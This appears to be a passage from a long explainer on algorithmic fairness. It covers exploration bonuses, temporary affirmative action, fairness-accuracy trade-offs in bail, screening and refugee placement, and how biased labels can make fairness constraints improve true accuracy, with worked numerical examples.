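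With ten majority candidates and one minority candidate, this hardly ever happens. If half of all candidates are below average, the chance that all ten majority candidates are below average is 1 in 1,024, or about once in 1,000 vacancies. Komiyama and Noda prove that in a simple version of the model, only slightly more than ten majority candidates are enough to create a substantial risk of what they call perpetual underestimation, where no firm ever hires from the minority again. The required majority grows very slowly with the number of vacancies, reaching about twenty candidates for a million vacancies. In their simulations, the problem was rare when the groups were equally large and became more common as the majority grew.

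Regret measures the damage as the total skill that firms lose compared with always hiring the candidate who would look best if firms read everyone's characteristics correctly. Under perpetual underestimation, regret grows roughly in proportion to the number of hires, because firms never learn to read those characteristics correctly.

### A subsidy that ends

They propose a subsidy. For each candidate, the government estimates skill at the top of the plausible range. If a firm hires the candidate, the government pays it the difference between that estimate and the ordinary one. This leads self-interested firms to follow an upper-confidence-bound rule. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so a hundred times as many hires means about ten times the regret, and the average loss per hire keeps falling. The total subsidy grows at a similar rate.

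These payments shrink but never stop. Komiyama and Noda therefore designed a hybrid, which ends the subsidy for a candidate once the uncertainty is small compared with the ordinary variation between candidates. By then a good minority candidate will sometimes beat the majority candidates without help, and each such hire adds data. Regret still grows only with the square root of the market's size, while the total subsidy hardly grows. In a simulation of 1,000 vacancies, the hybrid did slightly better than the permanent subsidy and cost much less.

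They reach a similar conclusion about the Rooney Rule, a policy from American football that requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In their model, each firm can interview two people. The rule ensures that minority candidates are interviewed, which corrects firms' underestimation of them. But when the majority is much larger, its second-best candidate is often better than the best minority candidate, and a permanent rule denies that person an interview even after firms have learned to judge both groups correctly. Dropping the rule after 100 vacancies lowered regret and made hiring fairer.

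The case for temporary affirmative action is that it fixes a shortage of data, so it is no longer needed once the data exist. The guarantee for the hybrid assumes that the groups are identical, but the guarantee for the basic upper-confidence-bound rule does not, so firms that follow that rule will also learn about real differences. They may then hire some groups less often permanently, and Komiyama and Noda accept that fairness and efficiency would often conflict in that case.

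Evidence on temporary policies is mixed. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) subsidised hiring from a group of workers that firms in a laboratory market had discriminated against. The subsidies practically eliminated the discrimination, and their size and duration made little difference. According to Komiyama and Noda, however, the effect did not last if the policy ended before people changed their beliefs. Outside the laboratory, Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Miller in which temporary affirmative action led to lasting gains in minority representation. It therefore seems sensible to end a preference when beliefs have caught up with the evidence, which may not happen on a date set in advance.

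### When a preference weakens the incentive to train

So far, workers' skills have been fixed. The argument changes in Coate and Loury's (1993) *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, where workers decide whether to acquire skills. Employers can't see directly whether a worker has trained, only the worker's group and score on an imperfect test.

The following invented numbers fit their simplest example. Two groups are equally able, and the minority is 5% of the workforce. Trained workers pass the test 70% of the time, untrained workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. A good job is worth 0.9 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer loses three times as much by giving the job to an untrained worker as it gains by giving it to a trained one, so it wants to be at least 75% sure that a worker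 is trained before giving them the job.

If employers give majority workers the benefit of the doubt when results are unclear, training raises a worker's chance of a good job from 20% to 100%. That gain is worth 0.72, so 72% of them train. Of those with unclear results, 79% are then trained, so employers are right to trust them. If employers don't give minority workers the benefit of the doubt, training raises their chance from 0% to only 70%. That gain is worth 0.63, so 63% train, and 72% of those with unclear results are trained, which is too few for employers to trust them. The employers' lower opinion of minority workers is then correct, but it is also the reason for the difference between the groups.

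A government then requires employers to put both groups in good jobs at the same rate. Because the minority is so small, the cheapest way to comply is to lower the standard for minority workers and leave the majority's unchanged. Employers start giving good jobs to some minority workers who fail the test, which makes training less worthwhile for that group. Fewer of them train, so employers have to accept more who fail, and this continues until the numbers reach those in the last column.

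| | Majority | Minority, before the policy | Minority, under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good job with training | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Chance of a good job without training | 20% | 0% | 69% |
| Share who train | 72% | 63% | 28% |
| Share who get a good job | 78% | 44% | 78% |

The minority gets as many good jobs as the majority, but the stereotype is now far worse and still true. If the government drops the policy, employers go back to the old standard and the gains disappear, so the preference would have to be permanent.

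This doesn't always happen. Coate and Loury prove that under some conditions equal placement must eliminate the stereotype, after which the government can safely withdraw the policy. Roughly, equal placement works if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training wouldn't be worthwhile for the average worker even with the best incentives. They think rewarding workers directly for getting better jobs is more reliable, since that makes training more attractive without lowering anyone's standard. They also consider a minority with higher training costs, for instance because of worse schools. In that case, even a modest preference can widen the gap in skills if standards are already fairly lenient.

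In their model, employers correctly believe that 63% of minority workers are trained, so hiring more of them as exploration would only confirm that belief. A single employer also could not change the figure, because workers respond to the market as a whole.

But their argument is weaker against an uncertainty bonus at the interview stage than against equal placement. An applicant who gets an interview because the firm knows little about people like them still has to do well in it, so they still have a reason to build their skills. Exploration can even strengthen the incentive to train. As Komiyama and Noda point out, workers whom employers underestimate have less reason to improve their skills, and correcting the underestimate gives them more.

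### Paying for uncertainty or for past hires

The diversity bonus in the hiring game resembles an uncertainty bonus because both shrink as the consultant hires more people from a group. When each hire brings exactly one result and the consultant has no other information, the number of hires is a reasonable measure of how much evidence it has about that group.

The two differ when hires and evidence don't come at the same time. The next table uses the simple uncertainty bonus from the theatre example, where n is the number of known results for Weki doctors.

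| Situation | Uncertainty bonus, 1/√(known results) | Hiring game's bonus, 1/(1 + past hires) |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant has hired four Weki doctors and knows all four results | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| It has hired four but knows only one result so far | 1 | 0.2 |
| It has hired none, but another town has shared the results of 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

In the second row, the hiring game's bonus is mostly gone before the consultant has learned much. This could easily happen with surgeons or teachers, whose results take years to appear. In the third row, the game pays the full bonus for a first Weki doctor even though the consultant has almost nothing left to learn.

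This matters most when the villages really differ. In the earlier example with hidden matches, even a consultant who knew every success rate made 9.6 fewer good hires because of the diversity bonus. That consultant would lose no good hires under an uncertainty bonus, because the bonus would be zero. If a consultant started out not knowing the rates, the uncertainty bonus would stop favouring the wrong villages once the evidence was clear.

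For the same reason, an uncertainty bonus can't guarantee diversity. In the hidden-match town, it would end in complete stratification. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gains from their bonus would not last if minority applicants were actually weaker. When they simulated a fall in the quality of minority applicants, the exploring algorithm selected far fewer of them once it began to detect the change.

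## The case for putting accuracy first

Once a system has learned how groups compare, further exploration adds no information. If Wekis really do succeed less often as doctors, the accuracy-first position is that the consultant should act on that difference, because anyone it places only for the sake of balance is more likely to fail. This position assumes that the measured difference is real and not an error in the records. Some of the strongest examples concern harm to the groups that equal rates are meant to help, so the position isn't just a preference for efficiency over people.

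### The fewest possible errors

In the earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants, 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would succeed in the job. The recruiter makes an error by hiring someone who would fail or rejecting someone who would succeed. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap between their base rates, for any algorithm and any amount of data. Here that gap is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

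The proof is short. Let s be the share of applicants that the recruiter hires, which under parity is the same for both groups.

- If s is below 0.6, the recruiter must reject at least 0.6 − s of group A who would have succeeded. If s is above 0.6, at least s − 0.6 of group A will be hires who fail. Either way, group A's error rate is at least the distance between s and 0.6.
- By the same reasoning, group B's error rate is at least the distance between s and 0.3.
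- Going from 0.6 to 0.3 by way of s can't be shorter than going directly, so the two distances add up to at least 0.3.

In symbols:

error rate A + error rate B ≥ |0.6 − s| + |s − 0.3| ≥ 0.3

The next table shows the lowest possible error rates, which only a recruiter who can see exactly who would succeed will reach.

| Share hired from each group | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Sum |
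|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 70% |

The recruiter can shift errors from one group to the other but can't get the sum below 30%, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. The 45% row is the earlier case of equal hiring for 90 vacancies. Equal hiring gives group B fifteen more jobs and fifteen more failures than hiring everyone who would succeed.

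The theorem has limits. It sets a minimum for the sum of the groups' error rates, so the total number of errors can still be small if one group is small. If group B is 5% of applicants and the recruiter hires 60% of each group, the errors affect only 1.5% of all applicants, although all of those affected are in group B. The theorem also doesn't show how many errors parity adds. A recruiter with poor information may already have error rates that sum to more than 30%, and then the theorem alone doesn't show that parity would make things worse. Approximate parity also lowers the minimum. By the same reasoning, if hiring rates may differ by ten percentage points, the sum can fall to 20%.

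Equal opportunity has no such minimum, since a recruiter with perfect information meets it without making any errors. How much accuracy the recruiter loses therefore depends on which fairness criterion they have to meet. With imperfect information, however, equalising error rates can also reduce accuracy considerably.

### One threshold or several

The best-known estimates of that price come from American courts, where judges use risk scores to decide which defendants to detain before trial. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and c the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. Then

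net benefit of detaining someone = p − c

This is positive only when p is above c, so a court that wants the largest total benefit should detain everyone whose risk is above c and release everyone else, whatever their group. If the law required equal detention rates, the court would do best by detaining the riskiest people in each group until it reached the required share. Because the groups have different distributions of risk, this would generally require a different threshold for each group. For example, the court might detain white defendants whose risk is above 10% and black defendants whose risk is above 20%. A white defendant with a 15% risk would then stay in jail while a black defendant with the same risk went home. Supporters of a single threshold can therefore claim that it is fair in one sense, since it holds everyone to the same standard.

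Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the downsides of three fairness rules using records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Each rule would have detained 30% of defendants. "Low risk" in the table means the person would have been released under a single threshold for all defendants.

| Rule | Detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
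| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not reoffend | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The calculation covers only immediate effects, so it leaves out any longer-term effects on a community when courts detain its members at twice the rate of others. It also uses arrests to measure crime.

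A single threshold doesn't guarantee fair treatment either, because a decision-maker can discriminate by choosing which information to use. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who has to jail defendants whose risk of reoffending is above 30%, but who wants to release every white defendant. In each group, 20% reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to divide black defendants into risk levels of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the arrests of white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are correct on average for both groups, yet only black defendants go to jail. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) compares this with redlining, in which banks illegally judge applicants by their neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history.

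In the game, the hiring consultant can judge people only by their village, but a real employer can usually look at qualifications or give a test. The accuracy-first position is therefore a poor defence of sorting people by group when better information about individuals is easy to get. The argument applies to the differences that remain after the employer has used that information.

### When equal rates harm both groups

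Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness rules can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. For instance, women generally go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men with comparable criminal records. A risk score that ignores gender therefore overstates the danger from women, and some places, such as Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men.

The accuracy-first objection to equal rates rests on what economists call infra-marginality. The share of a group above a threshold depends on everyone in the group, including people far from the threshold whose cases are easy. Two groups can face the same standard and still have different rates because one has more people well above it. Unequal rates are therefore weak evidence of unequal standards, and forcing the rates to match usually means changing the standards.

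*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from medical screening. It uses survey data on 18,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes. Screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above about 1.5%, since below that the cost and inconvenience outweigh the likely benefit. If doctors applied this threshold to everyone, they would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients.

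To screen 85% of each group instead, doctors would have to lower the threshold for White patients to about 1% and raise it for Asian patients to about 2.5%. Both groups would be worse off, because an Asian patient with a 2% risk would miss a useful test and a White patient with a 1.2% risk would have an unnecessary one. Ignoring race doesn't solve the problem, because a model that uses only age and body mass index underestimates the risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. With that model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they should have, and about 9% of White patients would have one they don't need.

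There are enough diabetes tests for everyone who would benefit, and an accurate decision about testing is also the best one for the patient. But jobs are scarce, and an applicant who is turned down loses something even if the employer's prediction was right. Equal hiring rates can therefore benefit the group with the lower base rate, at least if the additional hires keep their jobs for a while. The screening example shows that equal rates can harm everyone, but in hiring there will usually be winners as well as losers.

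Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold isn't always best. A bank might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run by using different lending standards for different groups, and a diverse student body may benefit all students. They argue that such goals need their own justification, and that equalising a statistic across groups is an unreliable way to reach them.

When something is scarce, it helps to see how much benefit would be lost at each degree of balance. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with a budget of $10,000 for rides to court, where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The policy that got the most people to court produced 730 extra appearances and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides reduced the extra appearances to 710, a loss of less than 3%. The right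 choice depends on how much the city values balance.

### A frontier for the town

A Pareto frontier is a curve that shows the best available combinations of two goals. At any point on it, improving on one goal means doing worse on the other. The following frontier for the town uses invented numbers. As in the earlier example, people from each village succeed 90% of the time in their matched class of job and 10% elsewhere, and each class has ten of the forty openings.

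Let m be the share of each village's hires that go to its matched class, with the rest spread equally over the other three classes. The expected number of successes is

40 × (0.9 × m + 0.1 × (1 − m)) = 4 + 32m

The table moves from full matching to an even spread in four equal steps, and each step reduces the number of successes by six. Some rows would need fractions of a person in a single game, so those rows show averages over a longer run of openings, scaled to forty.

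| Policy | Hires in matched class | Hires in each other class | Successes | Stratification index | Reduction in index per success lost in this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matching | 100% | 0% | 36 | 2 | |
| Three quarters matching, one quarter even spread | 81.25% | 6.25% | 30 | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| Half matching, half even spread | 62.5% | 12.5% | 24 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| One quarter matching, three quarters even spread | 43.75% | 18.75% | 18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
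| Even spread | 25% | 25% | 12 | 0 | 0.02 |

Giving up the first six successes cuts the town's index by about half, while giving up the last six reduces it by only 0.12. Per success lost, the first step removes about eight times as much stratification as the last.

This happens because the cost of moving a hire is constant while the benefit shrinks. Moving one hire out of the matched class always loses 0.8 of a success. The effect on the index depends on how uneven the village's jobs already are. If q is the share of hires in each unmatched class, moving a small share of a village's hires out of the matched class lowers the index by that share multiplied by

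log₂(m / q)

This is 6.6 at m = 97% and q = 1%, 2.8 at 70% and 10%, 1 at 40% and 20%, and 0 once the spread is even. Under full matching, anyone who knows a worker's village also knows the worker's class of job. A few exceptions quickly make that less certain, but further exceptions matter much less in a village whose people already work in every class.

The best policy under the diversity bonus, with seven matched hires and three others in each class, is also on this frontier. It brings 26.4 successes at an index of 0.64, and no other policy with as many successes has a lower index. So the bonus didn't waste any successes in that example, but it led the consultant to mix the villages more than the town may have wanted.

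The first steps may not always achieve the most per success lost. The shape of the curve comes partly from entropy, which is very sensitive to rare exceptions. After the first step the index has halved, but more than four in five workers are still in their village's usual class. The frontier would look different to someone who worries about pay gaps between villages. A village's average pay changes in proportion to the number of people who move, so each success lost would reduce the pay gap by the same amount at every step. Entropy is a better measure for someone who mainly wants every village to have at least a few doctors.

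### Placing refugees where they will find work

Governments already face this kind of choice when they decide where refugees should live. In the United States, resettlement agencies have mostly placed refugees where local offices have room. Switzerland has assigned asylum seekers to its cantons at random, in proportion to each canton's population. Neither method takes much account of where each person would do well.

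*Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that does this in three stages. It first uses past records to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, based on characteristics such as country of origin, language, age and gender. It then combines the predictions for each family into the chance that at least one member finds work. If two adults have chances of 30% and 20%, the family's chance is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%. Finally, it assigns families to maximize the average of these chances, without sending any location more cases than it actually received.

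The gain comes from differences in where people do well. French-speaking refugees from Africa, for example, benefit more from living in a French-speaking canton than in a German-speaking one. Suppose a French speaker has a 40% chance of work in Geneva and 10% in Zurich, while another refugee has a 30% chance in Geneva and 25% in Zurich. Geneva is better for both, but if each city has one place, the French speaker should go to Geneva. Their chances then add up to 65%, rather than 40% if they swapped.

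Bansak and colleagues tested the algorithm on past arrivals. For 919 refugees in the United States, the average chance of having work after 90 days rose from 34% under the actual assignment to 48% under the algorithm's. For 888 in Switzerland, the average chance of having work in the third year rose from 15% to 26%. The algorithm's figures are predictions about places where most of the refugees never lived. They may be too optimistic, because an algorithm that selects high predictions will also select some that are high by mistake. The researchers therefore called for a randomised trial.

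Switzerland has since run a randomised trial of placing asylum seekers by predicted outcomes. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the Swiss migration authority has been testing the algorithm since 2020, and about half of the asylum seekers in the pilot get a recommendation from it. *Policies for Refugee Integration* (Hainmueller, 2026), in which one of the algorithm's developers reviews 181 publications, reports that the trial improved employment within existing quotas. This is better evidence than the tests on past records, though it doesn't show that gains of 40% to 70% are realistic.

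The algorithm's accuracy also depends partly on the old system. Its predictions are reliable only if officials did not place people using information that is missing from the data, and random assignment in Switzerland met that condition. Random assignment also sent some French speakers to German-speaking cantons, which produced data on how they did there. If an algorithm sent every French speaker to Geneva, no new data would show whether Zurich had become a better place for them. So even a government that cares only about accuracy has a reason to keep assigning some people at random.

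### What fairness costs in refugee placement

The assignment with the highest total employment can be unfair to a whole group. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two groups of 50 refugees and two locations with 50 places each. Members of group A have a 90% chance of work in Location 1 and 70% in Location 2, while members of group B have a 20% chance in Location 1 and 10% in Location 2, so everyone would do better in Location 1.

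| Who gets the places in Location 1 | Group A, employed | Group B, employed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Half from each group | 40 | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| Group B | 35 | 10 | 45 |

An algorithm that maximises employment gives all the good places to group A, because these places raise employment by 20 percentage points for members of group A and only 10 for members of group B. Sharing the places equally lowers total employment by 5% but raises group B's by half.

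Freund and colleagues let policymakers set a minimum employment rate for each group and define that minimum in different ways. One rule guarantees each group the rate it could achieve with its proportional share of every location's places. In the example, this leads to the equal split. Another rule makes the worst-off group's rate as high as possible, which gives all of Location 1 to group B and lowers the total by 10%. Here too, the size of the loss depends on the definition of fairness.

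Refugees arrive over time, so an agency has to assign the first families before it has seen the rest. For each case, the researchers' main algorithm takes the predicted chance of work at each location, subtracts a penalty that reflects how scarce places there are, and chooses the location with the highest result. To protect a group that might fall below its minimum, it multiplies that group's predicted chances by some factor. In the example, a factor of two would make Location 1 count as much for group B as for group A.

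In simulations with data from the United States and the Netherlands, meeting the minimums lowered total employment by about 1% to 5%, and the main algorithm lost 1% or less. It sometimes fell short of the minimums for small groups, such as refugees from countries with few arrivals. A more cautious version that reserves some places came close to every group's minimum and lost at most about another 1%. Random assignment produced lower employment and often violated the same fairness rules.

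These losses are small compared with the 9% increase in violent crime in Broward County, although the two figures measure different things. One likely reason is that a minimum is a looser requirement than equal rates. Another is that many refugees probably have similar chances in several places, so moving them reduces their chances only slightly. The simulations also assume that the predicted chances are exactly right, which no real agency can do.

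### Drawing the frontier from limited data

The town's frontier was easy to draw because the success rates were known. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study what happens when a designer has to estimate it. They consider one model that must serve two groups, red and blue, as is common in American lending because of legal limits on separate models. Fairness here means that the model's predictions are about equally accurate for both groups. The designer chooses a point on the frontier by setting a weight λ between 0 and 1 and minimising

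λ × red group's error + (1 − λ) × blue group's error

For example, suppose the model must predict a single number for everyone, and the best prediction is 10 for the red group and 20 for the blue group. Each group's error rises by the square of the distance between the model's prediction and the best one for that group. With λ = 0.5, the model predicts 15, which adds 25 to each group's error. With λ = 0.9, perhaps because 90% of people are red, it predicts 11, which adds 1 to the red group's error and 81 to the blue group's. If the designer could use a separate model for each group, neither group would have any extra error.

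If the designer has few blue records and wrongly estimates that group's best prediction as 15, the model predicts 12.5 with λ = 0.5. The average extra error rises only from 25 to 31.25, but the red group's falls to 6.25 while the blue group's rises to 56.25, even though the designer chose equal treatment.

Fallah and colleagues prove that this unevenness is a general feature of estimation from limited data. They also derive estimation methods that minimize the worst-case loss, and show how to divide data collection between the groups. A designer who already knows how applicants' characteristics are distributed should collect more outcomes from the group with the larger weight and the more variable characteristics. A designer who doesn't know this should collect similar numbers from each group if the groups are very different. Halving the gap between the estimated and true frontiers takes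 about four times as much data, because the gap shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes.

In practice, putting accuracy first includes paying for data on the group with the fewest records. The case for exploration leads to a similar recommendation, but for a different reason. Here, the designer needs the data to know what would be lost in a compromise between the groups, even if no group is at risk of being shut out.

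### Why no checklist is complete

Designers often test a model against a list of fairness criteria, such as equal hiring rates and equal error rates. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that passing a finite list can never certify that a model is fair. Whenever the data of two groups differ at all, the model violates some criterion outside the list.

The proof treats the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion tests for a difference in one direction, so any finite number of criteria can miss a difference in another. For example, two groups might have the same average test score and the same share of people above the pass mark, while one has more people with very high scores. An employer who later raised the pass mark would then hire from the groups at different rates.

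The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every statistical difference as a possible violation, including many that nobody would think unfair. It does show that passing all the standard tests does not guarantee that a model is fair.

A second result in the paper is more useful for hiring. Call the share of good applicants whom an employer hires its hit rate, and the share of unsuitable applicants whom it hires its false-alarm rate. If both rates are the same for the two groups, then

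gap in hiring rates = gap in base rates × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose 60% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B are good, and the employer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% for both groups. It hires 56% of group A and 38% of group B. The 18-point gap is the difference in base rates (0.3) times the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate (0.6). To close the gap while keeping the hit and false-alarm rates the same across groups, the employer would have to hire good and unsuitable applicants at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random.

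Matsui Smola and Smola prove the same for the processed data that some developers feed to their models in the hope of making every later decision fair. If base rates differ, data that satisfy both kinds of equality contain no information about who will succeed. Partial fairness is possible, but at a fixed price:

hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ (gap in hiring rates + larger gap in hit or false-alarm rates) / gap in base rates

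If the base-rate gap is 0.3 and a designer allows a total gap of 0.06 on the right-hand side, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can differ by at most 0.2. Allowing 0.18 raises the limit to 0.6. Unlike the town's curve, this frontier starts as a straight line, so the first steps towards fairness reduce accuracy as much as the next ones do.

Designers therefore have to choose which gaps to allow. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring. Designers can also accept small gaps instead of requiring exact equality. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) recommends this for the rate at which a model misses true cases.

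Once designers decide how much weight to give accuracy and fairness, they can compute the best available compromise. Matsui Smola and Smola did this for two sets of income data and the Broward County data, and found that most of the existing methods for making data fair fell well short of it. They also found that requiring exactly equal error rates reduced accuracy only for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict, because the rule kept the model from using all the information it had about that group. An employer with similar data who insisted on equal error rates would make worse decisions about one group without improving decisions about the other.

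## The case that biased data creates the trade-off

Estimates of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy usually compare decisions with recorded outcomes. In the earlier example of 90 vacancies, hiring equal numbers led to fifteen failures because only 30 people in group B would succeed, compared with 60 in group A. Suppose those figures come from supervisors who marked half of group B's good work as poor. Then 60 people in each group would succeed, a recruiter who could see true ability could hire 45 good workers from each, and the fifteen failures would exist only in the records. The minimum error rate under demographic parity would also fall to zero, because it depends on the gap in true base rates.

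Exploration doesn't fix this kind of error. If 90% of Weki doctors succeed but supervisors mark a third of those successes as failures, the recorded success rate is 60% no matter how many Wekis the consultant hires. An uncertainty bonus would shrink as records accumulated, leaving the consultant confident in the wrong figure.

### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities an organisation wants to judge from the measurements it has. A college may want students with perseverance, but it sees only grades, test scores and perhaps a questionnaire. To infer the qualities from the measurements, it has to assume something about how the two are related.

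One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the measurements are roughly accurate. If so, the college should treat applicants with similar measurements similarly, even if it admits groups at different rates. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups are alike in the qualities that matter and any gap in the measurements is a distortion. If so, the college should admit the groups at similar rates.

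Friedler and colleagues show that each policy does harm if the college's assumption is wrong. If the test exaggerates the gap between groups, treating equal scores equally carries that exaggeration into admissions. If the groups really differ, equal admission rates mean turning away stronger applicants from one group in favour of weaker ones from the other. Both assumptions can be false at once, since a test may exaggerate a real difference.

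"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim rather than a factual one. On this reading, the groups do differ, but for reasons outside people's control, such as bad neighbourhood schools, so the college should treat them as if they were alike. Friedler and colleagues use the same mathematics for both readings, but the argument that fairness does not reduce accuracy depends on the factual one. If the groups are in fact alike, equal admission rates need not lead to more failures, but if they differ because of bad schools, more of the admitted students may fail.

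Crime data show why someone might think biased data creates the trade-off. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes a case where one group is much more likely than another to be arrested for the same crime. A model that learns from arrests will then overestimate how often members of that group reoffend. The Broward County estimates of how much extra crime fairness rules would cause also used arrests, so some of that increase may reflect policing. A court normally can't measure true reoffending, so it can't determine from its records alone whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased data.

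### A rule that is less accurate on paper

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) examines whether an employer who cares only about accuracy might still want a fairness rule. It considers two ways that records can misrepresent a disadvantaged group.

Under-representation bias occurs when some people are missing from the data and their absence depends on how well they did. Suppose 60 of a group's 90 strong applicants succeed, but two thirds of those who succeed leave for other firms before anyone records their results. The records then show 20 successes and 30 failures, so a program trained on them will reject strong applicants from this group. Label bias has a similar effect, but the people stay in the data with the wrong result.

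This invented example has only label bias. A firm has tried out 1,000 people, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group had strong applications. In both groups, 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones truly succeed, but supervisors mark half of group B's successes as failures. The signs of a strong application differ between the groups, so the firm can't apply group A's rule to group B.

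| | Group A | Group B, in truth | Group B, in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants who succeed | 320 of 400 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Weak applicants who succeed | 80 of 400 | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

A program that maximises accuracy on these records hires strong applicants from group A and nobody from group B, because even group B's strong applicants appear to fail more than half the time. Suppose the firm adds an equal opportunity constraint, which requires the program to hire the same share of each group's recorded successes. The most accurate rule that meets the constraint is to hire every strong applicant from both groups. This rule hires 320 of group A's 400 recorded successes and 40 of group B's 50, or 80% of each.

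| Rule | Correct decisions, by the records | Correct decisions, in truth |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 790 | 740 |
| With the constraint | 770 | 800 |

Fairness raised true accuracy from 74% to 80%, the best any rule could do with the available information. But an auditor with access only to the records would report that it had lowered accuracy from 79% to 77%.

### Why the constraint works

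By the theorem, under certain conditions, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records is also the truly most accurate rule. The proof must show that the truly most accurate rule satisfies the constraint and that no other rule satisfying it is more accurate on the biased records.

The constraint permits the best rule because the bias affects successful people at random. The best rule hires 80 of group B's 100 true successes. If supervisors mislabel half of those 100 as failures, regardless of how strong their applications were, the rule still hires 40 of the 50 who remain labeled as successes, which is the same 80 percent. Deleting successes from the data at random would also leave this share unchanged.

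A rule might instead hire some weak applicants while rejecting some strong ones. One strong applicant yields as many successes on average as four weak ones, both in the records and in truth, so the program can replace four weak hires with one strong hire without changing its hit rate. Each swap reduces recorded errors by three on average in either group. The program can keep swapping until its rule errs only by rejecting strong applicants or only by hiring weak ones. The constraint then forces it to be equally strict or lenient with both groups.

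Suppose the program is too strict and rejects 10% of strong applicants. Judged by the records, this gains two correct decisions in group B but loses 24 in group A, where the records are accurate. Group A's accurate data therefore keep the program from being too harsh on group B. The number of errors changes in proportion to how strict or lenient the program is, so the only other rules that could be best are hiring nobody and hiring everybody.

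Blum and Stangl's two conditions rule out those extremes. Let r be group B's share of the population and η the noise, which is the share of people who turn out differently from what the best rule predicts. Let ν be the share of group B's successes that supervisors mark as failures, and let s and f be the shares of group B's true successes and true failures that stay in the data. The conditions are

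(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)s − ηf] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)f − η(1 − 2ν)s] > 0

When the first condition holds, the best rule makes fewer recorded errors than hiring nobody, and when the second holds, it makes fewer than hiring everybody. In the example, r = 0.2, η = 0.2, ν = 0.5, and s = f = 1, so the left-hand sides are 0.44 and 0.64.

Neither expression in square brackets can be lower than −1, so both conditions hold whenever (1 − r)(1 − 2η) is greater than r. Equal opportunity then works however severe the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled successes remain. This is true, for instance, if group B is at most a third of the population and the noise is below 25%. But if group B is half of the population, the noise is 20% and supervisors mark 90% of its successes as failures, the first condition fails and the program would hire nobody from either group.

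In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting. They also show that the conditions are still sufficient when some people are harder to predict than others, as long as the noise stays within a limit.

### Other fairness rules may not work

Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it also requires equal false-alarm rates. It can overcome under-representation bias, but not label bias. In the example, the best rule hires 80 of group A's 400 recorded failures, or 20%. It hires 60 of group B's 150 recorded failures, or 40%, because so many of them are really successes. Because these rates differ, equalized odds rules out the best rule.

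Demographic parity, which is closer to the diversity bonus, would work in this example because mislabelling removes nobody from the data and the best rule hires half of each group. It can fail when people are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group would succeed and the firm can tell exactly who, but half of group B's successes are missing. Only a third of group B's remaining members would succeed, so the best rule would hire a third of them and half of group A, which violates parity. Sharma and Deshpande worked out exactly when demographic parity leads to the best rule in this setting.

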